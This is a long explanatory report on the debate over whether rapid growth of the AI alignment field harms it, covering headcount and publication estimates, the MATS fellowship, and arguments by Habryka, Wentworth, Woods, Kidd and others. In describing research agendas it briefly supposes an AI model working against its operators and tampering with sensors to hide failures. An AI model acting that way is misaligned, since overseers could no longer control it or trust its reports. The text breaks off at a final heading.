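# Whether Rapid Growth of the AI Alignment Research Community Is Harmful

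## The size of the field and what the dispute is about

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. About six hundred people did this or closely related technical work full time in 2025, according to one public count, but the true number may be twice that. They work at AI companies, non-profit institutes, universities and government agencies. The field was tiny until about 2020 and has grown quickly since, partly because charitable funders pay for field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people.

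People who agree that alignment matters disagree about whether this growth helps. Critics say that a fast influx makes the field harder to coordinate, fills it with weak ideas and spreads its talent thin. Supporters say that the field is far too small for its task and that recruiting is among the most useful things anyone can do. Both sides want AI to be safe, so much of the dispute is about facts: how many researchers there are, how fast their number is growing, and what happens to a young science when newcomers arrive faster than its members can teach them.

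In this report, "AI safety" includes alignment as well as evaluation, policy and governance. "Capabilities research" means work that makes AI systems more powerful, whatever its effect on safety.

### What alignment researchers do

Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how clever or moral it is. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives two examples. An aligned system might be too stupid to carry out its user's request, and it might help a ruthless scammer run a phishing attack because the scammer wants it to.

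Most of the daily work is experimental and resembles other machine learning research. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to check an AI's work on tasks too hard for the checker to do unaided. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators, and they design monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage it could do. A small group in agent foundations uses mathematics to study what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about itself.

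Each of these is a research agenda, an approach that several people can work on together, and no agreed theory connects them. Alignment researchers therefore often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared concepts, methods and model solutions that let members of a mature science agree on which problems matter and when someone has solved one. A pre-paradigmatic field does not yet have these. Two alignment researchers can accept the same experimental result and disagree about whether it is relevant to the problem, while a chemist can usually tell whether another chemist's result is sound and useful.

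### Who employs them and how they get in

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (Stephen McAleese, 2025) lists 67 active technical organisations with an average of nine people each. It counts 50 people at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the largest of them, 40 at Anthropic, 31 at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and 30 at Google DeepMind. The smaller organisations include university groups, usually a professor with several students, and start-ups such as the interpretability company Goodfire.

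Newcomers typically enter the field by one or more of four routes. Many start in a university group, where students read and discuss the arguments together. Others take an online course. The largest provider, BlueDot Impact, has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021 with a staff of seven, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. A third route is a mentored fellowship, in which a newcomer spends some months on a project under an established researcher. A prominent example is MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), which began as a part-time project of Stanford students. It now runs three cohorts a year, and it offered its autumn fellows ten weeks with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, a stipend of $5,000 a month and a further $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026). AI companies also run placements. *AI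 Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes a new Anthropic Residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, whereas the field's training is mostly for people at the start of their careers.

These programmes seem to influence who enters the field. 80,000 Hours reports that over 60% of the several hundred people in AI safety surveyed by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, named a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their path. The survey cannot show how many of them would have entered the field without those projects.

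### Counting the people

For 2025, McAleese estimates about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work or the equivalent in part-time work. In 2022 he estimated 300 and 100. The technical figure is the closer of the two to the size of alignment research, but about a fifth of it comes from groups he classes under evaluation, security or forecasting.

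He searched for organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn page and published work, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety. He then fitted curves to the totals from 2010 to 2025 and estimated that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%.

The 21% figure is probably too low for recent years. McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present staff in each year since its founding, so his model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower. A reader who had been around in 2015 thought that at most 30 people did this kind of research then, compared with roughly 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. His two separate estimates, 300 and then 600 three years later, imply growth of 26% a year, though some of that rise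 comes from a longer list of organisations.

The field's current size is less certain than its growth rate. Another reader noticed that McAleese always revised his counts for past years upward, as if each new search found people who had already been in the field for years. The reader inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the current count, which would put the technical side at 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the change in how he modelled past staffing explained part of the pattern. But he conceded to a critic on the EA Forum copy of the post, a technical safety researcher in academia, that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations, which leaves out many others who work on safety. For example, the count excludes a professor who studies language models and spends half the week on alignment methods. The critic also thought that Chinese institutes were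 missing. On the non-technical side, errors inflate the count. An employee of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence guessed that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs were relevant.

The biggest uncertainty about the field's size is how many people work on safety at the AI companies. McAleese gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic 85 technical FTEs between them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March 2026 Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, reported 373 people working full time on safety at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. The companies had declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to count them by searching LinkedIn, company websites and news articles.

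Glass.ai used a broad definition that included work on computer security and on chatbots' effects on users' mental health, as well as people on temporary fellowships and participants in schemes that pay outsiders for finding bugs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called the result too low and again gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic said that Glass.ai's count of 119 "materially understates" its staff whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Putting Glass.ai's 373 in place of McAleese's 85 would raise the technical total to about 890. The definitions differ, so this is not a better estimate, but it shows how much the total depends on three or four employers that will not disclose their staff numbers.

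80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students now hold full-time AI safety roles. If McAleese's total of 1,100 were right, almost everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. Either the field is much larger than his count or BlueDot's definition of a safety role is broad, and quite possibly both.

McAleese's data stop in September 2025. Another year of 21% growth would have added about 125 technical FTEs. By comparison, 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 research fellows would go through AI safety programmes in 2026. Some people do more than one fellowship and others return to a degree, so the two numbers are not a count of jobs and jobseekers. Still, if programmes train 2,000 people a year, either the field will soon become much larger or most of them will go elsewhere.

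### Counting the papers

Publications have grown at a very different rate. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) studied whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. To find the safety research, they collected the 69,290 main-track papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. They had language models read each title and abstract, and kept a paper only if safety was a main goal of the work. The number of such papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Some of the labels are surely wrong, but a second model from a different family agreed with 85% of the final decisions to keep or drop papers, and errors of that size could not produce a 38-fold rise.

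| What is counted | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety FTEs (McAleese) | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% |
| Non-technical safety FTEs (McAleese) | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) | 71% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) | 107% |
| All papers at the same conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 6,946 (2020) | 20,160 (2025) | 24% |

Extending McAleese's 21% growth curve back to 2020 gives about 230 technical FTEs that year. If the same people wrote the papers, their output rose in five years from one conference paper for every seven researchers to two per researcher. Researchers don't become fourteen times as productive that quickly, so the two series must be measuring different things.

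The main difference is whom they include. McAleese counts people by employer, while Silva and Oduro count papers by subject, whoever wrote them. A doctoral student in a language processing group who writes one paper on jailbreaking and two on translation adds a paper to Silva and Oduro's count but no FTE to McAleese's. The conferences also nearly tripled in size; as a share of all accepted papers, safety rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Definitions probably account for some of that rise. Silva and Oduro's safety class covers highly capable systems, and they put robustness work on narrower models into a separate reliability class. Few researchers had a highly capable system to study in 2020. As machine learning moved to large language models, researchers brought their old questions about robustness and explanation to the new models, and those papers now count as safety. Publishing habits also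 changed. The safety community grew up mainly outside universities, and work once posted on blogs now often goes to conferences.

The headcount is the better guide to how many people work on safety full time, while the paper count better shows how much the rest of machine learning now works on safety topics, chiefly interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. The difference matters to the dispute because field-builders can speed up or slow down their own recruitment but have little influence over a natural language processing group that takes up jailbreaking on its own.

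### Growth on the capabilities side

Nobody seems to have a good count of capabilities researchers. A reader of McAleese's post guessed from a chart that their number was growing by 30 to 40% a year. Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) says the frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year since 2022, though that growth includes sales staff and lawyers. The widest measure comes from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, which found about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development since 2010. Most of those jobs are in building and deploying products, and the number of postings is not the same as the number of people employed.

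The conferences are growing by 24% a year, which looks close to the growth rate of the safety organisations. However, papers are a poor proxy for growth at the companies, which publish little of their most important work. If the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 35% a year and the number of technical safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers halves in about six years, even though the number of safety staff more than triples. Supporters of recruitment worry about that ratio. Many critics focus instead on the 21% growth rate, because it affects how many of a researcher's colleagues are new.

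### Three questions that people run together

The dispute took its present form around 2022 when, according to Kidd, an influential memo warned that "mass movement building" would dilute the quality of AI safety. By 2023 the criticism was common enough that MATS, which Kidd helps to run, published a reply, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*. The reply listed three charges against programmes like MATS: that they produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or training places, that they supply talent to capabilities research, and that they fill the field with people who are naive or defer too much to their seniors. MATS called these concerns real and important. Because they are about different things, it helps to ask separately whether the field is too small, whether it is growing too fast, and whether it is recruiting the wrong people.

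Whether the field is too small depends on the size of the task. Replying to a reader who thought his totals were tiny, McAleese cited the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000, as evidence that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. By that standard, technical AI safety in 2025 was too small by a factor of three to five. The comparison is rough because his figures came from ChatGPT with web search, and because both projects had a defined goal, which a pre-paradigmatic field lacks.

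The concern about speed is about absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers a field can mentor, employ and use well in a given time. A reader of Kidd's essay compared the problem to "Eternal September". On Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, new students arrived each September and took some weeks to learn the customs. From 1993 commercial providers brought in newcomers all year round, and the old users never caught up. The reader argued that below a certain rate of growth, each intake has time to absorb what a community knows before passing it on to the next. This argument sets no limit on the community's eventual size.

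Kidd reports that applications to the MATS fellowship are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field is growing only 1.25-fold. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. These figures show that places are scarce, but not whether the right response is to open more places or to stop inviting people to apply.

The question of whether growth brings in the wrong people concerns skills, motives and seniority, and it is the hardest to settle because the field has no shared standard for judging people. One critic told Kidd it was obvious that the median MATS participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test had consistently gone up. They could both be right, because the critic cared whether participants could explain why AI might threaten human survival, while Kidd was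 reporting on technical ability. Critics use "dilution" to mean a fall in the share of the field's people or work that is good, but they and their opponents disagree about which people and work are good. Dilution can also happen while the absolute amount of good work rises, so proving it would not settle whether the field had lost anything.

The answer to all three questions can be yes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 600 researchers and needs 3,000. Two hundred of the 600 can supervise, and each can take on one newcomer a year. Recruiters bring in 400 newcomers a year, nearly all of them recent graduates. This field is too small by a factor of five, it is growing too fast because half of each intake has nobody to learn from, and it is recruiting the wrong people because it lacks supervisors. If 100 of those 400 places went to experienced scientists who could supervise after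 a year of settling in, the field could properly train 300 newcomers the following year instead of 200, and it would reach 3,000 sooner.

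## The argument that fast growth damages the research

Critics of fast growth usually argue that newcomers make the people already in the field less productive, or lead one another astray, so that the amount of good research can fall as the field grows. This is a stronger claim than that a field will waste some of its recruits if it takes them on faster than it can teach them. Critics describe several ways this decline could happen, each resting on different premises, so it is possible to accept some and reject others.

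### Newcomers take up senior researchers' time

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, made much of this case while arguing with Kat Woods of the non-profit Nonlinear on the EA Forum. The forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has supplied much of alignment's money and many of its recruits. Woods had written that slow progress on alignment was no reason for despair, because most important discoveries had taken thousands of scientists and, by her count, only about 150 people worked on the technical problem full time (half of McAleese's later estimate for 2022). Habryka answered that a company with a hard technical problem picks its very best people and supports them well, rather than putting 10,000 people on it.

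Habryka argued that a small number of researchers account for most of the field's chance of finding a way into the problem, and that newcomers need those researchers' time. He concluded that past some rate of arrival, the field loses more work from its best people than it gains from the new ones. He believed the field was already in trouble because many of the people he rated most highly, perhaps most of them, were busy dealing with newcomers. Top researchers he interviewed also often complained that their surroundings had become worse for intellectual work as people with less context filled them, though he added that not everyone reported this.

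Woods replied that she had in mind 10,000 people spread over hundreds of organisations. Each person would deal with about as many colleagues as a researcher does now, and might find like-minded ones more easily. This answers the complaint about crowding better than the complaint about time, because hundreds of new organisations would need hundreds of leaders, who for some years would have to come from the same small group. Woods conceded that the field could not yet absorb that many people.

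Habryka's evidence is weak because he chose whom to interview and had no record of how those people had previously spent their time. The time spent on supervision is also not simply lost, since some newcomers become supervisors themselves. But if the field keeps growing at the same percentage rate, the number of newcomers rises as fast as the number of supervisors, so the burden on each supervisor never gets lighter.

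### Large groups conform

Habryka's second argument has three premises:

1. Nobody yet has a good approach to alignment, so progress depends on people trying different ones.
2. People in a larger community are under more pressure to agree with one another.
3. The pressure removes more variety than the extra people add.

A growing field therefore explores less. Woods agreed that the field needed variety but thought growth would increase it. She argued that there were surprisingly few research agendas, so more people would produce more of them and improve the odds that one was right. Cities are more inventive than small towns for a similar reason.

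Habryka thought this was true of problems that people have strong incentives to make progress on, but that in alignment the difficulty is getting people to aim at the right problem. He also thought that large groups become cautious because one member can harm the group more than any member can help it. He saw this in EA, where members worried more about damage to the movement's reputation as it grew. Woods doubted that size was the cause, since people had already worried about reputation when the movement was small.

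COVID-19 was Habryka's main example. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who said that public health authorities first planned to treat the virus like earlier ones, then switched almost together to lockdowns and masks after the world's elites had talked it over. Authorities also rejected unusual ideas such as challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. Habryka pointed out that more countries and researchers could have experimented in 2020 than in any earlier pandemic, yet he saw much less variety in government responses.

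He granted that the scientific response was probably more innovative than in earlier pandemics. That is a large concession, because alignment researchers are more like the scientists than the regulators. Nobody can forbid an alignment researcher to pursue an unpopular idea the way a health ministry can forbid a trial, but a funder can refuse to pay for it. Conformity in alignment seems more likely to arise this way, and that risk depends more on the number of independent funders than on the number of researchers.

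Habryka also had some evidence from alignment. He said promising new agendas had become much rarer over the previous five years, while EA grew, and that most people who had been involved that long told him the same. Another reader saw a "Cambrian explosion" of groups and agendas. Habryka agreed about the groups but thought nearly all the agendas on the reader's list were at least five years old. The list included eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't see for themselves. Habryka classed ELK as a new version of an older approach to scalable oversight, though he would have counted it as a new agenda if he had used finer categories.

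Even if new agendas became rarer, growth may not be the reason. Woods suggested that the first people in a field may be unusually talented, or that they had to invent agendas because none existed yet, while later arrivals could choose an existing one. She also suspected that Habryka's acquaintances had become so pessimistic about alignment that any new idea would look bad to them.

The two came closest to agreeing on organisation. Woods said conformity is a problem for large groups that have to coordinate, and that to change her mind Habryka would have to show that more start-ups lead to less innovation. He replied that most people entering alignment want mentors, structure and a community, so in practice they do have to coordinate. He had also visited start-up communities in Germany and university incubators where everyone seemed to chase the same measures of success. Woods thought it would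 be very surprising if about 150 researchers turned out to be the best number, though Habryka had not claimed that it was. He believed a research field could be set up to grow much better than alignment was, and she agreed entirely. They still disagreed about whether growth without such changes would help or hurt.

### Nobody can measure success

Over a long enough period, money is a rough measure of which start-ups succeeded. Habryka thought alignment had no such measure, and he expected a field of 10,000 people to work towards whatever replaced it. The reasoning is familiar from other large institutions. Funders and employers must compare researchers somehow, and when a field is too large for them to read the work and know the people, they rely on things they can count, such as papers. Researchers then change what they do to increase the count.

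Habryka's example was cognitive psychology, where researchers pursued low p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and a low one makes a finding easier to publish. Habryka's impression, which would be hard to test, was that the whole field produced less useful insight than the psychologist Daniel Kahneman did while he was actively publishing.

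John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave a more detailed account in a discussion about whether the field should seek government money. He believes that scientific fields have a "median researcher problem", in which typical researchers decide which ideas spread, even when the best researchers know better. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, he expected that projects only nominally relevant to alignment would quickly grow to more than 90% of the field, and that the people running them would set the standards for the next grants. He thought cancer research survives something like this because clinical trials eventually show whether a treatment works.

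Wentworth's opponents offered counterexamples. One argued that 300 perfectly coordinated people would have achieved far less against cancer than the present inefficient system has. Another pointed to France, which funds unusually many secure academic posts and has won 13 of the 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, compared with 15 for the United States. A third said that machine learning makes good progress despite being huge and largely publicly funded, perhaps because experiments give quick feedback and the top conferences reject about three in four papers.

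In all these fields, somebody can check the work. A mathematician can follow a proof line by line, but an alignment paper may contain a valid proof about a system that doesn't resemble any real AI. Wentworth granted that some alignment research gets good feedback, but argued that the dangerous problems are the ones where feedback is poor, since people can usually deal with a failure they see coming. Much of the dispute over growth depends on whether he is right. If researchers can learn from experiments on present models how later ones will fail, a large field can correct its mistakes as cancer research does.

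Readers also questioned whether the median researcher matters so much. In most fields, influence belongs to a few prominent people and laboratory heads, and typical engineers copy the best engineers, whose machines visibly work better. One reader remembered a researcher saying, before many published psychology findings failed to replicate, that the whole field stood on shaky foundations but this was how the game was played. That researcher already understood the problem. Where bad incentives are to blame, recruiting cleverer or fewer people won't fix them.

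Alignment training shows signs of such incentives. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, a MATS mentor wrote that even when mentors want participants to spend their time thinking, participants' careers benefit most from projects with visible results. The mentor thought most of the projects at a recent poster session looked shallow, but acknowledged that three months is too short to complete deep work. The mentor had started selecting people who would be happy to think for the whole period without producing anything.

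### Newcomers have the same ideas

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth argued that making many small bets on new alignment researchers works only if the bets are different. He was replying to people who sometimes advise funders to support nearly everyone who wants to try alignment, as a venture capitalist would, on the grounds that the best few researchers will achieve more than everyone else combined and nobody can pick them out beforehand. Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. People with a background in theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out people's goals from their behaviour. Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of that.

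Suppose, for illustration, that each distinct idea has a 2% chance of working. A hundred newcomers with a hundred independent ideas have an 87% chance that at least one works. If they have only five ideas, the chance is about 10%. Twenty people working on one idea may well improve its odds, so the true loss is smaller, but a funder who assumes that a hundred people means a hundred independent ideas will still greatly overestimate the chance of success.

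Wentworth had the impression, from what he called very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful. He had trained about a dozen people at MATS that summer, mainly by having them look for flaws in their own and each other's plans, and he thought this had saved the median participant around three years. He expected that most of the training could be given to many more people. A reader objected that bad first ideas are no argument against funding newcomers, who will presumably learn faster if they can do research full time. Wentworth answered that he wanted funders to pay newcomers specifically to get past those ideas.

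Other researchers doubted that the ideas were bad. Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, called them reasonable directions and said that a newcomer's mistake was to treat "entire research topics unto themselves" as solutions. If he is right, newcomers converging on the same ideas matters much less, because a research topic can use many people. Quintin Pope thought the community dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. He agreed that rewarding an AI for making someone smile was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but he had never seen a clear account of why it was bound to fail.

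Radford Neal, a statistician, was more worried about the training, in which an experienced researcher explains why a newcomer's idea can't work and the newcomer moves on. The explanation may be wrong, and people who get used to hearing such dismissals in person are less likely to notice the error. Wentworth said that for this reason he gave his trainees very little feedback on their ideas and preferred them to criticise each other. Neal's point still supports growth, since people who have not absorbed the standard objections are the most likely to notice when one of them is wrong.

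### The field rewards easy problems

Wentworth had hoped that alignment would mature into a field with agreed methods and make faster progress. By December 2024, he thought that most of its members were working on easy problems unlikely to affect whether humanity survives. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In research, the streetlight effect means working on what is easy to measure or publish instead of what matters most.

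He explained it with two imaginary graduates who enter the field through a programme such as MATS. Alice spends some months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AIs argue opposite sides so that a human can judge between them. He gets a small but tangible result, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Neither he nor his funders can easily tell whether the result matters. As this repeats, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not they work on the important problems.

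Wentworth saw the same selection in companies, where a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy will adopt the expert theory most compatible with racing ahead. He also described a habit he called flinching away. His third character, Carol, reaches the hard part of ELK, which is how to tell whether anything has gone wrong when the AI may have tampered with the sensors. She sees no way to start, so she turns to an easier problem and justifies the switch afterwards.

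None of this requires the field to grow quickly, since funders who reward visible output would favour Bob over Alice in a field of any size. Wentworth's argument involves growth in its account of who joins. He said that EA student clubs had been the main source of recruits, and that they supplied fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thought a person needs roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to see a way into the hard problems, and he had not found a way to replace the years of study with training. He therefore wanted the field to recruit physicists, who would form a community mostly separate from the existing one. This is an argument for recruiting different people, and it would apply equally if the field were growing half as fast.

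The post has a serious weakness as evidence. Wentworth said at the start that he would take the streetlight claim as given, and he sent readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also wrote that people who flinch will always find a rationalisation, which makes it hard to see what a researcher could say in reply. One reader argued that if the approaches were doomed, Wentworth should be able to persuade the capable people working on them, and doubted that he could.

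A hostile reviewer said that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible work on tractable problems, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. MATS had reported in 2023 that its median participant was a master's or doctoral student and that only 10% were undergraduates. This does not quite refute Wentworth, since he was describing where people first enter the field and thought that even doctorates in machine learning fell short of the standard. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's observation that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work regardless. A more favourable reviewer found Wentworth's account of recruiting and of flinching insightful, but thought that a researcher with good taste could do great work out of curiosity without aiming directly at the whole problem.

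Some researchers who share Wentworth's interest in theory disagreed with his diagnosis. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference he had praised as an exception, called blanket dismissals of mainstream alignment work silly. Another researcher blamed the neglect of theory partly on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that its style of research was hopeless. On that account, the field would have moved away from theory even without new recruits.

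### Good work becomes harder to find

Gao's observation offers some comfort only if good researchers can carry on amid the bad work. One commenter in an online discussion of the field's growth argued that they may never get started. The commenter used "fake" alignment for research that carries the name but does not address the real problem. The argument needs these premises:

1. Newcomers learn what alignment is from whatever they happen to meet first.
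2. In a field that is mostly fake alignment, they will mostly meet that.
3. Some able people would do useful work after meeting good examples but not after meeting a crowd of bad ones.

By this argument, bad work does harm even if the people doing it would otherwise have contributed nothing. The commenter compared a newcomer who finds MIRI alone with the same newcomer finding MIRI alongside 10,000 fake alignment researchers. The commenter added that MIRI was only an example and that readers could substitute their own standard.

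Another participant asked whether the number of real alignment researchers would fall, since each newcomer might be less likely to become one but there would be many more newcomers. The commenter agreed that more recruits would mean more real researchers if the share of able people among them stayed the same, but expected that share to drop, because a field that recruits more widely reaches people less likely to understand the problem. Whether the number rises or falls then depends on whether the growth in recruits outweighs the drop in the share who are able. The commenter objected only to expanding without much thought, since a field can't easily send people away again.

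Wentworth illustrated the same danger with a folk tale. A farmer forces a leprechaun to show him the tree where its gold is buried, and ties a ribbon round the trunk. The leprechaun promises not to remove the ribbon, but when the farmer returns with a spade, every tree in the forest has one. Wentworth thought a little bad research was harmless, but with enough of it, competent researchers would struggle to find each other and outsiders could no longer rely on a randomly chosen expert.

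Nobody can say how much of the field is fake in the commenter's sense without first deciding what the real problem is. *PSA*, written by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, points out that little of the field's work is indisputably an attempt to work out how to align superintelligent systems. It takes no position on whether that is bad.

Ryan Kidd of MATS says he does not really understand the worry about dilution. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that the field can let many people in at the start and apply high standards later, when it awards grants and places on selective programmes. He adds that moderators can make poor posts less visible if they fill the forums, and that funders can slow the field down as a last resort. He also thinks recruiting could raise average quality, because most clever people are still outside the field.

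The critic who had told Kidd that MATS participants were getting worse doubted that selective admission could maintain quality. The critic argued that rejected applicants stay around, feel they deserve a place, and learn what the selectors look for, which makes every test of talent less informative. Universities have faced similar pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar at every round for four years without feeling much pressure from rejected applicants, though he said it might come later. He also cited the programme's falling acceptance rate. This did not reassure the critic, because more applicants for each place means more people trying to beat the test.

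### Too naive or too deferent

Another charge is that MATS programmes make people defer to their seniors, adopting their views without checking the reasons for them. This is almost the opposite of the charge that newcomers are naive. A newcomer has a few months with a prominent mentor, needs that mentor's good opinion, and knows too little to argue. If many people enter the field this way, the mentors' mistakes spread through it, and its members' agreement looks better supported than it is.

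MATS responded in 2023 with a list of practices. It told participants to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors think without adopting their conclusions. A month into the in-person programme, each participant had to submit a plan naming the danger their project addressed and explaining how the project would help. MATS invited speakers who disagreed with one another, and it mixed participants from different mentors' groups in housing and discussion groups. Several participants changed mentors during the programme when their interests shifted. These measures are sensible, but the list does not show whether participants ended up thinking more independently.

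A reader noticed that two of the complaints against MATS, dilution and too much deference, call for conflicting remedies. Inexperienced people often develop naive views because they learn from each other instead of from someone who knows more, so part of the remedy for dilution is more deference. The reader thought newcomers should at least begin by deferring, and wanted more mentors willing to teach. MATS had said that participants spent far more time with their peers than with their mentors, which it considered a safeguard against deference, but the reader thought this was closer to being the problem.

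MATS replied that it chose participants partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's thinking, because a field where nobody learns what the experts think fills with overconfident beginners who repeat the same basic mistakes. It added the plans and the debates so that participants would not then all accept the experts' views and leave the field stuck with its existing approaches. Wentworth's training at MATS was similar. His participants practised predicting what he would say about a proposal, and he took it as a good sign that some of them could do this and still disagree with him. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought that this kind of exercise had on average hurt the field, because too many people had learned to think in a crude version of the concepts of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder.

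Growth makes both failures more likely when the number of good mentors lags behind. Participants who get less of a mentor's time can rely on their peers' guesses, or they can adopt the mentor's conclusions without the reasons, which take longer to explain. The same person can do both, with naive ideas about method and borrowed ones about which problems matter. Variety among the mentors would help, but it depends on who selects them. Kidd says MATS relies heavily on a committee of experts to select them, and concedes that the choice of committee introduces some bias.

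### Which premises could be checked

Most of these arguments rest on personal impressions, but several of their premises are factual claims that people could test without first agreeing on which research is good.

| Premise | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Newcomers take time from the best researchers' own work | Compare senior researchers' diaries before and after a large intake |
| A larger field explores less | Have judges who don't know the dates group proposals into agendas, then count new ones each year |
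| Funders reward visible output over important work | Compare later funding for people who reported a dead end and people who reported a small success |
| Most newcomers have the same few ideas | Collect applicants' first proposals and sort them by approach |
| Early exposure decides what newcomers work on | Give similar groups different introductory reading and follow their choices |
| Trainees take over their mentors' conclusions | Record their views before and after, and ask them for the best case against the mentor |

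The tests would not show whether work on today's models will help to align much more capable ones. Wentworth's streetlight argument and the argument about fake alignment both rest on the assumption that most of it won't, while Kidd and Hubinger think much of it is worth doing. The critic in the discussion of Kidd's essay suggested a way to settle such disagreements by offering Kidd a bet on how a list of AI safety organisations would turn out after five years, judged by a small panel that both sides trusted.

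## The argument for recruiting quickly

Supporters of fast recruitment mostly accept that newcomers take up senior researchers' time and that many of them will never do good work, but they think the field loses far more by staying small.

### A neglected problem

The oldest argument is that alignment is neglected. When few people work on a very important problem, nobody has started some of the useful tasks, so one more person should add more than they would in a crowded field.

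In 2022, Woods argued against despair about AI alignment, first because so few people had worked on it. The number working on the technical problem had grown from about five to 150 in a decade, but she guessed that solving it would take tens of thousands of people several decades. She also thought researchers were bad at judging how close they were to a solution. Wilbur Wright, for example, believed that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. This shows that a discouraged expert can be wrong, but not how often, because people rarely retell the cases where the expert was right.

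In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people doing machine learning research. About seven of OpenAI's 400 employees were on its team for aligning systems more capable than people. The research itself alarmed him more than the small number of researchers. In his view, much of it was theory with little connection to real models. He thought the AI companies' best plan was to keep rewarding models for answers that people rate highly, and to have AI systems help with supervision once people could no longer judge the answers.

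He still believed that alignment was solvable. He wrote that the effort spent on it so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of a solution was almost no evidence that the problem was too hard. He wanted the world's best machine learning researchers to work on it, in projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. The field mostly trains people at the start of their careers, so he was asking for a different kind of recruit as much as for more recruits.

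Some of this is now out of date. McAleese's count of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, and experiments on real models are now the field's main activity. Olson reported in Mint that safety staff made up a little over 3% of staff at four leading companies, compared with under 2% for the OpenAI team Aschenbrenner described, though her definition was much broader than his. But AI has also become far more capable since 2023, so the field may be no less neglected relative to its task.

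Habryka's reply to Woods, that adding people rarely solves a hard problem, also applies to Aschenbrenner. Habryka thought it was easy to find efforts by thousands of people that achieved much less than a group of 20. He also said that many people who enter alignment are confused about the problem and end up doing capabilities research under an alignment label. If so, extra people could make things worse. The argument from neglect therefore needs the further premise that the next person's attempt will help, which doesn't follow from few people having tried.

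One of Aschenbrenner's readers argued that no AI could be aligned with everyone, because people, companies and states want conflicting things, and that research that seems to promise a solution encourages companies to develop AI faster. The reader wanted the effort to go into slowing AI down. Another reader replied that an AI that reliably followed the wishes of almost any normal person would be an acceptable result. Aschenbrenner had a similarly modest goal of getting AI systems to do what their operators tell them.

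### A few months' work for a whole career

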